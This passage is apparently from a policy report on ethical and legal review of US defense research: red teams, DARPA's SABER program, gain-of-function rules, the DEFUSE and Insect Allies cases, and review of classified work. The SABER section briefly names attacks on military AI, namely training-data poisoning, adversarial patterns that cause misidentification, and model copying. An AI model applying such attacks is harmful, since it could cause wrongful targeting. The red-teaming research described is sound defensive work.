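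The most detailed official study of red teams is *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense. It divides red teams into substitute enemies, devil's advocates and sources of independent judgment. The substitute enemies include both people who break into computers and people who invent countermeasures to weapons that do not exist yet.

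### Why red teams fail

The chairman of the Defense Science Board called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". According to the task force, some teams do not take the job seriously, and others try to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. Its members said they had rarely received a clear statement of objectives when they served on red teams. A team may be too far from the people who make decisions, or have too little contact with the program to say anything useful about it. Teams that play an enemy often give the enemy American habits of thought.

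A capable red team can still have little influence. In one missile defense exercise, organizers asked about six young officers and civilians, most with recent engineering degrees, to defeat American defenses using commercial parts and no classified information. Different groups completed more than a dozen of these missions, and some of their devices worked in flight tests. Yet the task force could not tell whether the exercise had much effect on the missile defense program.

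The organizers of Millennium Challenge, a large war game in 2002, had promised the enemy commander some freedom to improvise. The task force concluded that the organizers had scripted events so tightly that the game was more of a demonstration than an experiment. Sponsors can largely determine a red team's findings by controlling what it is allowed to do.

The Navy's program to protect its missile submarines did much better. From the early 1970s, its staff looked for ways the Soviet Union might find the submarines. They had steady funding, access to technical details and freedom to criticize, and they answered to a senior official outside the submarine program who could order corrections. On the Living Foundries committee, by contrast, a member's objection reached DARPA's director through the manager of the program in question. The Navy also had an unusually strong reason to listen, because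 a submarine the enemy can find is useless as a deterrent. A program manager has no comparable reason to welcome an ethical objection.

The task force relied on briefings and its members' experience and did not measure results, so its list is best read as informed opinion. Later reports are consistent with it. The DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2012 that the Pentagon's cyber red teams were not effectively reporting their results to the organizations they had tested. In War on the Rocks, a former member of US Central Command's red team recalls that many commands kept such teams after the mistakes of the Iraq invasion, but that the military later stopped investing in them.

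Some of the task force's advice is poorly suited to ethics reviews. The task force regarded a red team that leaks its findings as a failure, because managers stop confiding in critics who talk to the press. Confidentiality is sensible when the finding is a weakness in a submarine's defenses, but it mainly protects the sponsor when the team has found that a program will harm civilians and the sponsor has ignored the finding. A fair compromise would keep technical details secret but guarantee the team access to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

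The task force also warned that sponsors often call in a red team after they have spent too much to change course, and that a heavy-handed team that arrives too early can kill a promising idea. Arriving too early seems less of a danger when the team is studying misuse, because it can assume that the technology works and ask what follows, without judging whether it will.

### A red team for ethics

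The National Research Council suggested in 2014 that the Pentagon could adapt its red-team practice to raise ethical concerns about research. It did not work out the details, but it did show that secrecy need not prevent ethical review. Reviewers can often discuss a secret program's ethics without referring to its secret parts, and people from outside the program who have security clearances can examine the rest.

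IARPA's Aladdin program would have been a good subject for an ethics red team. It produced software that searches videos by their content, and Matheny's example was finding martyrdom videos made by the Islamic State. A technical red team would try to hide such a video from the software. An ethics red team could play the interior ministry of an authoritarian state and use the software to find everyone who had filmed a protest. The team might then recommend restrictions on who could receive the software, or conclude that the ministry could already buy equally good software. Either result would be more useful than a general warning about surveillance.

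There is no public record of DARPA or IARPA running a red team of this kind. DARPA's ELSI assessment comes closest, because the adviser and the program team assume the program will succeed and discuss how it could be misused. But they do so cooperatively, and nobody has the job of arguing against the program. Matheny wanted people who were sincerely trying to break the technology and were not the program manager's friends.

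### SABER

DARPA's current work on AI red teaming belongs to the first of the three activities. Its program Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) aims to build a red team with the tools and methods to attack military systems containing AI under realistic conditions. An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from, place a pattern on a vehicle so that a camera misidentifies it, or copy a model by studying its answers. AI companies also use the term "red teaming" for attacks on their own models.

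The work has some ethical value. If a painted pattern makes a drone mistake a bus for a missile launcher, the drone could kill the passengers, and commanders should know about that weakness before they rely on it. But SABER takes the system's purpose as given. Its red team can report how often an attack makes the drone choose the wrong target, but is not assigned to ask whether the drone should choose targets at all, who might buy it later, or what a police force would do with it.

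SABER would be a good test of Matheny's questions. A tested set of methods for defeating American military AI would be valuable to any country that expects to face it. If the methods leaked before the armed services had repaired the weaknesses, the United States could be worse off than if nobody had collected them in one place. The usual reply, which is probably correct, is that enemies will look for the same weaknesses anyway. How strong that reply is depends on how quickly repairs follow the red team's attacks, and DARPA could include the speed of repairs in the program's milestones.

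## Screening biology proposals for misuse

An IARPA director could add or drop questions about misuse, but the rules for biology come from the White House and apply to every agency that funds the research, including DARPA. They were written to address dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life sciences research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm to people, animals, crops, the environment or national security. Anyone who wants federal money for such work has to accept a review of it.

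Federal funding matters because the government has few other ways to compel a review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. One program regulates who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous agents, but federal policy otherwise generally does not cover privately funded research.

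### From a list of pathogens to a ban

The first DURC policy, issued in 2012, followed a dispute over whether journals should publish certain experiments with bird flu. It required federal funders to search their portfolios for projects that used any of 15 agents and toxins and might produce any of seven dangerous effects. A second policy, in 2014, gave much of this work to research institutions. Researchers had to notify a committee at their university or company, which decided whether the project was DURC. If it was, the funding agency had to approve a plan to reduce the risk. An institution that ignored the rules could lose current and future funding.

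A list is simple to apply, but dangerous work can easily fall outside it. The 15 listed agents did not include SARS-like coronaviruses or any plant virus, and within a few years DARPA was considering work on both.

Guidance issued in 2017 recommended that departments review, before funding, any work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The health department set up a panel to conduct these reviews. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel only ever reviewed a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. A panel that sees so few cases can do little screening, but the approvals do not prove it was lenient, since its existence may have discouraged the worst proposals.

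In 2024 the government combined these policies into one, which was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month, President Trump ordered a replacement, which took 14 months. His order also suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful.

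### The rules since July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously damage society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, making it resistant to treatment, and re-creating an extinct pathogen. The policy has no list of agents, and it covers those that harm only plants or animals.

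Research that could potentially have one of these outcomes may go ahead after a review, which works as follows:

1. Before applying, the researcher states in writing whether the project falls into either category.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. Another official at the institution certifies the application.
3. The funding agency checks the researcher's answer and looks for risks that the institution missed.
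4. If the agency is considering the project for funding, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan might restrict access to the laboratory or require the team to alert a journal before submitting a paper.
5. A single review board for the whole government examines the documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
6. The agency decides, and makes the plan a condition of the award. The committee reviews the plan every year, and the agency must approve any changes.

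The researcher is therefore the first to identify a risk, and the funding agency makes the final decision on the plan. The board may audit up to a quarter of each year's declarations that a project is harmless. If ongoing work may have entered the banned category, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a factor in the government's payment decisions, so an institution that makes a false certification could face a fraud claim.

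The policy has no general exemption for defense. It covers contracts and "Other Transactions", flexible agreements that DARPA often uses, as well as grants. But it permits developing medical defenses against biological weapons, and an agency head can request a review within 30 days for work critical to national security. It does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

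Its weakest point is the board's authority. The ban on the most dangerous work is binding, but the board only makes recommendations on everything else. The policy does not clearly prevent an agency from funding a project over the board's objection, which leaves the final decision to the agency that wants the research. Bills introduced in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk research, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. Senator Rand Paul reported one of them, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), to the full Senate in September 2025.

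ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard", but scientists disagree. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the reaction, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long advocated stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out both too lax and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, sees it as an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch's criticism is easy to understand, because projects that pose a "substantial risk" are banned while those that pose a potential risk are only reviewed, and experts will often disagree about which is which. Forty projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis,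 which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The government was due to set up the board by October 18, 2026, and agencies were due to issue guidance for institutions by November 17. There is no public record of whether either deadline was met or whether the Pentagon has issued its own guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### DEFUSE and the PREEMPT program

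In January 2018, DARPA called for proposals for Preventing Emerging Pathogenic Threats (PREEMPT), a program to keep animal viruses from spreading to people (Inside Government Contracts, 2018). Its manager, the physicist Jim Gimlett, told congressional investigators six years later how proposals were selected (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, *Interview of Jim Gimlett*, 2024). DARPA staff who help choose proposals sign nondisclosure agreements, and the Pentagon had to authorize Gimlett to speak.

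Gimlett and his staff had studied the federal rules before writing the call and found them too narrow. Each policy covered different pathogens, and he read the 2017 guidance as excluding wild animal viruses that had not infected people. PREEMPT would also fund basic research, and DARPA had no formal means of restricting what basic researchers published. Gimlett, the program manager, worried that a team might stumble on a more dangerous virus and publish its genetic sequence the next day. He therefore had the call require every applicant, whatever virus they studied, to explain how they would slow or halt the work if they found such a virus and how they would communicate the results. Federal policy did not require this of every applicant.

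DEFUSE was a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit led by Peter Daszak. Its partners included the University of North Carolina, the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and PARC, the laboratory that had worked on the privacy appliance for Total Information Awareness. The team wanted to study bat coronaviruses and reduce the risk that they would spread to people. It asked for $14.2 million, according to *Rejection of DEFUSE Project Proposal*, a summary by DRASTIC, an activist group that investigates the origin of COVID-19.

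Daszak pitched the project at a meeting for applicants on January 30, 2018, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024). He then sent DARPA a short outline. DARPA encouraged him to continue and reminded him, as it reminded everyone, to address safety and ELSI. Gimlett asked his superiors whether a Chinese partner was acceptable, and they said yes. As he remembers it, the outline did not mention engineering viruses. That part first appeared in the full proposal, after which DARPA's process allowed no more feedback.

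The Pentagon later released part of Gimlett's written assessment under freedom of information law, and the released text is included in Marshall (2024), a letter from Senator Roger Marshall. "Regulatory and ELSI issues are not discussed," Gimlett wrote. The team had covered risks to public health and animal safety but not mentioned gain-of-function research or DURC, although its approach potentially involved both. If DARPA selected the project, he wanted the contract to include a DURC risk mitigation plan with "a responsible communications plan".

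### Why DARPA said no

Gimlett told the investigators that he had three main reasons for rejecting DEFUSE. The applicants had not discussed regulation or ELSI. They had not explained how data from engineered viruses would help predict natural outbreaks, which was the purpose of PREEMPT. And they had said they did not need to address gain-of-function research because the official definitions did not cover their work. He agreed about the definitions but had asked for a plan anyway. When the investigators asked, he said the lack of a plan had affected the decision.

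This is unusually good evidence that an ethical review mattered, because it includes a written objection from the time and a statement from the official who made the recommendation. But it does not show that the missing analysis would have been enough on its own.

The assessment also raised scientific problems. The proposed bat vaccine might reach the animals in uneven doses, and it might not protect against the variety of coronaviruses in the caves. DRASTIC's summary adds that the team had not explained its statistical methods or how it would build on its earlier work. Gimlett declined to recommend funding "for the above reasons", which included the lack of any discussion of ELSI. He raised DURC only after that, as an issue to fix in the contract if DARPA funded the project. He also wrote that DARPA might fund several parts of the project if more money became available, which suggests he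 did not consider the work too dangerous to support.

DARPA received more than 30 full proposals and funded about five, so most applicants would have been rejected whatever they wrote about ethics. Two of the three reviewers rated DEFUSE "selectable", meaning they judged it worth funding in whole or in part.

Daszak testified that DARPA rejected the proposal because it had run out of money, and that it had never suggested safety was the reason. The second claim is hard to accept, since Gimlett said DARPA had formally sent EcoHealth his letter, which raised concerns about gain-of-function research and DURC. But Gimlett's account has limits, because he was speaking after a pandemic had made the proposal notorious, and he did not remember what he had told Daszak in particular when DARPA offered losing applicants a phone call. The Intercept (2021) was probably right to report that DARPA rejected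 the proposal "at least in part" over such concerns. It also quoted virologist Vincent Racaniello, who thought the benefits of the research far outweighed its risks.

Comparing the winning and losing proposals would help settle whether safety plans decided which ones DARPA selected, but DARPA has not published that comparison. The plans would look decisive if all the winners had submitted good ones and several scientifically strong losers had not.

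On the scale of four outcomes, DEFUSE counts as "work stopped", with ethical review as one of several causes. This rating covers only DARPA's funding. Gimlett knew of no part of the proposal that DARPA funded, but the rejection does not show whether the applicants did any of the work with other funding. That question became part of the argument over the origin of COVID-19, on which US intelligence agencies disagree.

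### Insect Allies

DARPA (2016) presented its Insect Allies program as a way to protect mature crops within a single growing season. Insects would carry modified viruses to plants already in the field, and the viruses would give the plants useful traits, such as drought resistance. DARPA awarded more than $27 million to university-led teams for a four-year plan ending in large greenhouse demonstrations.

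In October 2018, Reeves, Voeneky and colleagues, a group of European biologists and legal scholars, argued in *Science* that other countries might take the program for weapons research, though they did not claim to know DARPA's motives. They first questioned why DARPA's call for proposals insisted on insects when spraying could probably deliver all the peacetime benefits that DARPA advertised. American farmers already have spraying equipment, and in an emergency the government could expand spraying much faster than it could breed insects.

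They also argued that a weapon would be easier to build than the farming tool. A useful trait requires a precise change that regulators, farmers and food buyers would all have to accept, and no country had a clear procedure for approving crops altered in this way. Damage requires much less, and Reeves said in the Max Planck Society's *A step towards biological warfare with insects?* (2018) that killing or sterilizing a plant is "very much easier" than making it resist herbicides or insects. The critics therefore thought the program might appear to breach the Biological Weapons Convention, and that merely announcing it could prompt other countries to start their own.

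They knew of no public assessment of the program's implications for ethics, trade or international security. They suspected this was because DARPA funds research through contracts, but acknowledged that congressional committees might have seen assessments in private.

Gizmodo reported that DARPA rejected the article as "misleading and peppered with inaccuracies" and complained that the critics had never contacted it. DARPA said, for instance, that it was funding four teams, not three. Blake Bextine, the program manager, denied that DARPA was making biological weapons but accepted that the technology could have dual uses. He said that was why he had set up the program as open university research, with regulators and ethicists taking part. All the work took place in closed laboratories, greenhouses or other secure facilities, and the insects would have built-in limits on their lifespan. DARPA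 also said that not all farmers had spraying equipment.

Bextine also said that the government agencies responsible for agricultural safety had reviewed the program, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Pentagon bugs study stirs bioweapon fears*. This is compatible with what the critics said, because an agricultural regulator would check whether the insects could escape from a greenhouse but would have less reason to consider how foreign governments saw the program.

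DARPA's openness is evidence against a hidden weapons program, but publishing the results would teach other governments the methods as well as reassure them about American intentions. DARPA did not expect to restrict publication, though the critics thought it might have to reconsider. Jason Delborne, an expert on the social effects of genetic engineering, told Gizmodo that their concerns were appropriate and agreed that DARPA had not justified its use of insects well.

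DARPA did not announce any change to the program in response. The first team announced its contract in July 2017, so the plan would have run until about 2021, but there is no clear public account of how the program ended or what its ethicists advised. Bextine cited the safeguards to defend the existing plan, and the limit on the insects' lifespan was already in the original call for proposals, so they do not count as a redesign prompted by the article. On this evidence, the outcome was "concerns only recorded".

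### What a screen of proposals misses

The DEFUSE applicants proposed the worrying method themselves, and DARPA could compare it with what it had asked for in PREEMPT. In Insect Allies, DARPA itself required the feature that worried critics, the use of insects, so a team that proposed spraying instead would have failed to meet the requirements. Reviewers screening the proposals would have checked each team's safety measures and probably approved them, because nobody at that stage is responsible for judging whether the call for proposals was a mistake.

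The federal rules of the time would not have helped much in either case:

| Rule | DEFUSE | Insect Allies |
|---|---|---|
| DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 | Outside the list of 15 agents | Outside the list of 15 agents |
| Guidance of 2017 | Outside it, as Gimlett read the text | Outside it, since plant viruses do not cause human pandemics |
| The program's own call for proposals | Required a safety and communication plan for any virus | Required insects, with a limit on their lifespan |
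| Policy of July 2026 | Probably banned, at least the work in China | Probably needs review by the new board, and could be banned |

The 2026 policy would have made it riskier for the DEFUSE team to hold that its work was not gain-of-function research, because the team would have had to sign a statement saying so, open to audit and backed by penalties. The policy would also have required the team to stop and report if the results turned dangerous, which is close to what Gimlett wanted.

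Any screen depends on what applicants disclose. In a comment on a draft of DEFUSE, Daszak told his colleagues he was trying to "downplay the non-US focus of this proposal". Gimlett was disappointed to learn of the comment, but he softened his criticism when investigators showed him that the final version openly assigned some tests to Wuhan. He doubted that knowing about it at the time would have changed the decision.

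Outside critics could question the purpose of Insect Allies because they did not work for DARPA or compete for its money. But they had to rely on public documents, got at least one fact wrong, and published almost two years after the call for proposals, when the teams already had their contracts. The new federal board would be independent of DARPA and could object to a feature that DARPA had specified, but it too would see the work only once a proposal was up for funding. The easiest time to question the use of insects was before DARPA published its call, when changing the plan would have required only editing the draft.

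## Legal and treaty review of classified research

The critics of Insect Allies could make their case because DARPA had published its call for proposals. Only people with security clearances can examine a secret program, and the government decides who gets a clearance. Some of the Pentagon's classified work is still subject to binding review in three areas: experiments on people, new weapons, and compliance with arms control treaties. These reviews differ in how early they happen and in whether anyone from outside the government takes part.

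### Secret experiments on people

The rules for secret research on human subjects grew out of an inquiry into Cold War experiments. In January 1994, President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to examine reports that the government had funded and conducted unethical experiments. In its October 1995 report, the committee accepted that secret research on people could sometimes serve the national interest, but thought it should be a "rare event".

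According to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the government could still conduct classified research on human subjects. Researchers had to follow the Common Rule, the federal policy that requires review boards and informed consent. But the rule allowed exceptions to consent, and classified studies got no special review.

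In response to a Pentagon order of February 1994, the Defense Intelligence Agency reported in a memo, since declassified, that it had one secret project that counted as research on human subjects. The deputy secretary of defense had approved the project, and the staff who took part had to sign a consent form approved by the agency's general counsel. The project was probably Star Gate, which tried to use psychics as spies, since the memo is filed with that program's papers. The memo names no approvals from outside the Defense Department.

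In March 1997, Clinton issued a memorandum on such research. In a statement the next day, Clinton (1997), in *Statement on Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*, recalled promising that the committee's report would not be left "to gather dust". The memorandum, printed in the Federal Register's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997), adopted most of the committee's recommendations but weakened the most ambitious one:

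| What the committee recommended | What the memorandum required |
|---|---|
| Informed consent from every subject | The same, with no waivers |
| Telling subjects which agency is the sponsor | The same, except in studies of minimal risk where the answer could expose intelligence sources or methods |
| Telling subjects that the project is classified | The same, with an explanation of what "classified" means |
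| Approval by an independent panel of experts and citizens, all cleared and all from outside the government | An ordinary review board with at least one cleared member from outside the government, and a right of appeal |
| Permanent records of the panel's deliberations and of consent | Permanent records |

Clinton told the agencies to turn the new protections into formal rules within a year. An agency that had not done so by then could not conduct or support any secret research on people. Under the memorandum, a project would go through these steps:

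1. The researcher submits the study to a review board. The full board has to consider it, because the memorandum rules out the expedited procedure available for some ordinary studies.
2. The board weighs the risks and decides whether volunteers would need classified information to give valid consent.
3. A majority of the members present can approve the study.
4. Any member who thinks the board should not have approved it can appeal to the head of the agency sponsoring the research.
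5. If the agency head sides with the majority, the dissenter can appeal again, to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director can approve or reject the study, or give the decision to a new board made up entirely of cleared people from outside the government.
6. The agency head must also approve each secret project personally.

The second step deals with whether volunteers need classified information to give consent. Suppose the Army wants to test a classified headset that sometimes causes seizures. A volunteer can probably consent after hearing about the seizures, without learning how the headset works. But if the danger comes from the secret part, the board would have to insist that volunteers learn about that part, which might limit the study to people with clearances.

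The appeal is the strongest protection for a dissenter in any of the reviews described so far. Under the memorandum, a single board member who objected to an approval could appeal to an official outside the Pentagon who does not work for the secretary of defense and has no stake in the project. The memorandum provides no similar appeal for a researcher whose project is refused.

A single outsider who needs a government clearance to attend, however, falls far short of the independent panel the committee wanted. The memorandum also, by its own terms, creates no rights enforceable in court, so a volunteer could not sue an agency for ignoring it. And a secret program to build a surveillance tool could go ahead without this review if it tested the tool only on invented data.

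Each September, agencies were to report how many secret research projects on people were under way, how many had ended in the past year and how many subjects each project had. The White House science office would send the totals to the president and to the armed services and intelligence committees in Congress, then publish them. A sudden rise from three projects to thirty would at least prompt questions, but the public would not learn from the totals what the projects were for, whether any board had refused one or whether any board member had appealed.

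The Pentagon put the protections into its Instruction 3216.02. The University of Nevada, Reno's guide for researchers, *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*, lists the main ones. The whole board must review a classified study, at least one voting member must not be a federal employee, and a member who disagrees with the decision may appeal to the secretary of defense. The guide does not mention a further appeal to the White House. If there is none, the instruction dropped the memorandum's best feature, a dissenter's right to appeal outside the Pentagon. However, the guide reflects the instruction's 2011 edition. The Department of Defense lists a newer edition, issued in April 2020 and last changed in July 2025, so the details may be different now.

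### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a country to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the agreement but never ratified it, and American reviews are based on the Pentagon's own regulations. The fullest account cited here, the National Research Council's *Established Institutional Mechanisms for Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Societal Issues* (2014), describes the rules as they stood in 2013.

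The office that is developing or buying the weapon asks for a review and supplies the information. Lawyers then compare the weapon's normal or expected use with the law of armed conflict. They do not have to imagine every possible misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A rifle is lawful even though someone could use it to shoot a prisoner. The lawyers can find a weapon legally unacceptable, so the review has real force, but it covers only what the service in question counts as a weapon:

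| Service and date of rule | What counts as a weapon | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Army, 1979 | Devices intended to injure, destroy or disable enemy people or property | Parts of a weapon system that do not directly cause injury or damage |
| Air Force, 1994 | Devices designed to kill, injure or disable people, or to damage property | Training devices, aircraft and other launch platforms, electronic warfare devices |
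| Navy, 2004 | Devices intended to injure, damage or disable, including non-lethal ones, and the components they need to operate | Ships, aircraft and other platforms that carry the weapons |

The services have revised some of these rules since, and the boundaries may have moved. But the definitions show how a system can influence who gets killed without counting as a weapon. Under the Army's definition, the software of DARPA's URSA drone would probably not have required review, even if a soldier fired because of its output. W. Hays Parks, a lawyer who conducted many of these reviews for the Pentagon, pointed out the general problem that the rules in effect exempt the parts of a system that do not cause injury.

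Parks nonetheless thought the process worked well. In his experience, program managers respected the laws of war and asked for advice early, especially when the lawyers had introduced themselves at professional meetings. As far as he knew, the review itself had never delayed a weapon, and delays occurred only when the requesting office had not supplied enough information. His account is useful because he knew the process from the inside, but he was judging his own work, and the speed of a review is weak evidence of its quality. A count of the weapons that lawyers had rejected or sent back for changes would be more informative, but the National Research Council does not give one.

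The National Academies observed that the review leaves out research and development, which is the larger gap. Parks said only that the review takes place "early" in the acquisition process, and in the summer of 2013 the National Research Council's committee knew of no more exact written guidance. Article 36 mentions the development of a weapon as well as its acquisition. But the committee interpreted the duty as excluding research not intended to lead to the purchase of a weapon, and DARPA, which stops at prototypes, can describe most of its work as research of that kind.

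Lawyers have a practical reason to wait, since they cannot judge a weapon's expected use before anyone knows what the weapon is or how soldiers will use it. A program to make drones cooperate in large groups might produce a search-and-rescue system or a bomber. But if lawyers wait for certainty, they see the design when changing it is most expensive. Daniels and Williams, who advised on URSA, showed that some legal questions can come much earlier, such as how many seconds an operator needs to disagree with a machine. A separate directive now requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before formal development begins.

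### Arms control compliance groups

Treaty review can start before a weapon is finished because some treaties also restrict research or development. The National Research Council notes that the Pentagon has processes for work that might conflict with these treaties. The current policy is the Department of Defense's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020), which replaced a directive the department issued on January 9, 2001.

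The 2001 directive assigned a "treaty manager" to each arms control agreement where one was required. The manager chaired a compliance review group, which the Pentagon would set up "as necessary". According to the Department of Defense, another version of the directive made the Pentagon's general counsel responsible for interpreting the agreements and gave the general counsel's office a seat on every group. The standard for review is therefore the treaty text as the general counsel interprets it.

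A group like this has several advantages over an ethics panel. Its members have clearances, they can consider work before it starts, and they apply a rule that the United States has promised other countries to obey. But the members work for the department whose projects they judge, and there is no public sign of an appeal to anyone outside it. The phrase "as necessary" allows a treaty to have no group until someone thinks a problem exists. A group can also examine only the projects it hears about, so it relies heavily on the people running a secret project to recognize a treaty problem and report it.

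The services have their own instructions, which show how close reviewers can be to the programs they review. The header of the Department of the Navy's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2018) assigns it to the Navy's research and acquisition branch and, within that, to the office that runs its submarine missile program. This makes some sense, because those missiles fall under nuclear treaties and the office knows the limits in detail. But a strict reading of the treaties would also constrain that office the most. The Department of the Air Force has 57 pages of instructions, which replaced three documents from 2018. Rules of that length suit nuclear treaties, which limit things inspectors can count, but are less help with a treaty that depends on a government's purpose.

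### The secret biodefense projects

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or possessing biological weapons but allows work on vaccines and other protection, which often uses the same microbes and equipment as weapons work. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the *New York Times* on September 4, 2001, revealed that the United States had been doing secret research that some officials thought tested the treaty's limits. The research, begun under President Clinton, imitated the main steps a country or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal. Officials said the aim was to understand the threat.

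According to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, the government had built a model of a biological bomb and a plant that could produce biological agents, and it planned to make a new strain of anthrax. The plant was in Nevada. According to International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001), a transcript of that day's Pentagon briefing, the anthrax project belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which was studying whether it could produce a modified strain to find out how dangerous it would be to American troops and civilians.

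The bomb was the hardest case legally. The treaty permits biological agents in types and quantities that have a protective purpose, so a small amount of a new anthrax strain for testing a vaccine is fairly easy to defend. Its clause on weapons bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". A defender of the project could argue that the government built the model to study it, not use it. A critic could reply that a bomb's design is hostile whatever its owner intends, and that any country caught with one would claim to be studying it. If a defensive program may include some weapon development, inspectors have little evidence to judge by except the quantity of germs a country produces and whether it has finished weapons.

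RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House spokesman called the work purely defensive and fully in accord with international agreements. The Pentagon's spokeswoman said the United States had complied with the convention in every instance. The official position, then, was that government lawyers had approved all three projects. But the government did not publish their legal reasoning, so outsiders could not tell how the lawyers had dealt with the clause on weapons.

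It is less clear who knew about the projects. White House officials said that the National Security Council and the appropriate congressional committees had been aware of the program, according to Infection Control Today's *US Government Admits to Defensive Germ Research* (2001), but this does not establish that any one committee knew about all three projects. The CIA had built the model bomb, while the factory and the anthrax plan belonged to the Pentagon, and different congressional committees oversee the two agencies. The Pentagon's compliance groups had no authority over the CIA. A reviewer who saw only the factory might reasonably have called it a useful demonstration of what terrorists could do, but one who also saw the bomb and the new strain of anthrax would have found it much easier to understand why another government might suspect a weapons program.

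The public had not known about the projects, and other members of the treaty apparently learned of them from the newspaper. The report came at an awkward time, a few weeks after the United States had rejected an agreement, strongly supported by European countries, to strengthen enforcement of the convention. Without it, the treaty still depended largely on each government's review of its own conduct. Yet Brugger found little international reaction, though the Acronym Institute (2001) listed an Associated Press report that the anthrax plan worried the Russians. The muted reaction is weak evidence that the projects were lawful, since allies have many reasons not to criticize the United States in public. The attacks of September 11 came a week after the newspaper report, followed soon by the letters containing anthrax, and biodefense became much harder to oppose.

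The disclosure did not immediately change the research. Watson (2001) reported in the London *Times* (*Secret US germ tests threat to treaty*) that the anthrax proposal was still awaiting final approval and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had confirmed the administration planned to proceed. Some officials had doubts, but there is no public evidence that treaty review led to any of the three projects being stopped or redesigned. On the four-outcome scale, they belong under "concerns only recorded".

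The Pentagon does not seem to have rewritten its rules because of the episode either, since the directive of January 2001 remained in force until June 2020. The clearest institutional change came at the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003, took over a large share of the government's research into biological threats, and set up an arms control compliance review for its own projects. This was sensible, because the new department would otherwise have had no such check. But the reviewers were again officials of the department that wanted the research, so the review did not address the main complaint about 2001, that the government had judged itself in private.

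### Can anyone outside a secret program review it?

The National Academies argue for reviewing secret work on the grounds that people can often discuss a project's ethics without discussing its classified parts, and that an agency can consult people with security clearances who have no connection with it.

The biodefense case supports the first argument better than one might expect, because the details that would help a terrorist could be separated from those that mattered for ethics. Without seeing a blueprint, any expert on the treaty could debate whether a country may build a copy of an enemy's bomb to study it, or whether it should create a more dangerous strain of anthrax to find out what it would do. The Pentagon's spokeswoman described the anthrax plan to reporters on the day it became public without having to explain how to modify the bacterium.

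But the argument is weakest for the period before September 4, when the existence of the projects was itself secret. An official who asked a dozen professors whether the treaty allowed a model bomb would have given them a good idea of what the government was building. An agency could hide the real question among several invented ones, or ask about a whole class of work, such as copying foreign weapons for study. It would get less precise answers, but could probably still learn from them that experts disagreed. Some programs are so unusual that even a general question would reveal them, and only cleared reviewers can be asked about those.

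The second argument already has some support in law. The 1997 memorandum required every board that reviews secret experiments on people to include a cleared outsider, and it allowed appeals to be heard by a board made up entirely of such outsiders. If the government can trust an outsider with a secret medical study, it is hard to see why it could not trust one with a secret surveillance program. In 2010, DARPA promised something similar for its classified privacy work.

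Many people with security clearances have spent their careers in the military, the intelligence agencies or the companies that work for them, and they may need to keep their clearances to earn a living. They will tend to assume that secret weapons research is legitimate, and perhaps share some assumptions about particular enemies. The National Research Council's *Findings and Recommendations* (2014) recognized that secrecy would narrow the range of views, but argued that discussing a project with cleared members of the affected groups would still be better than not discussing it at all. That is true, but it sets a low standard. An agency could do better by sponsoring clearances for a few people chosen because they disagree with it, such as a civil liberties lawyer or an arms control expert, and keeping them on long enough to justify the paperwork.

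The same committee wanted agencies to forbid staff to run projects "off the books", without the knowledge of the senior managers responsible for ethics. This rule is especially important for secret work. Outsiders can find an unclassified program through its contracts and press releases, but a reviewer of secret work depends on a list that someone else keeps, and even a good reviewer can't assess a troubling project that is missing from it.

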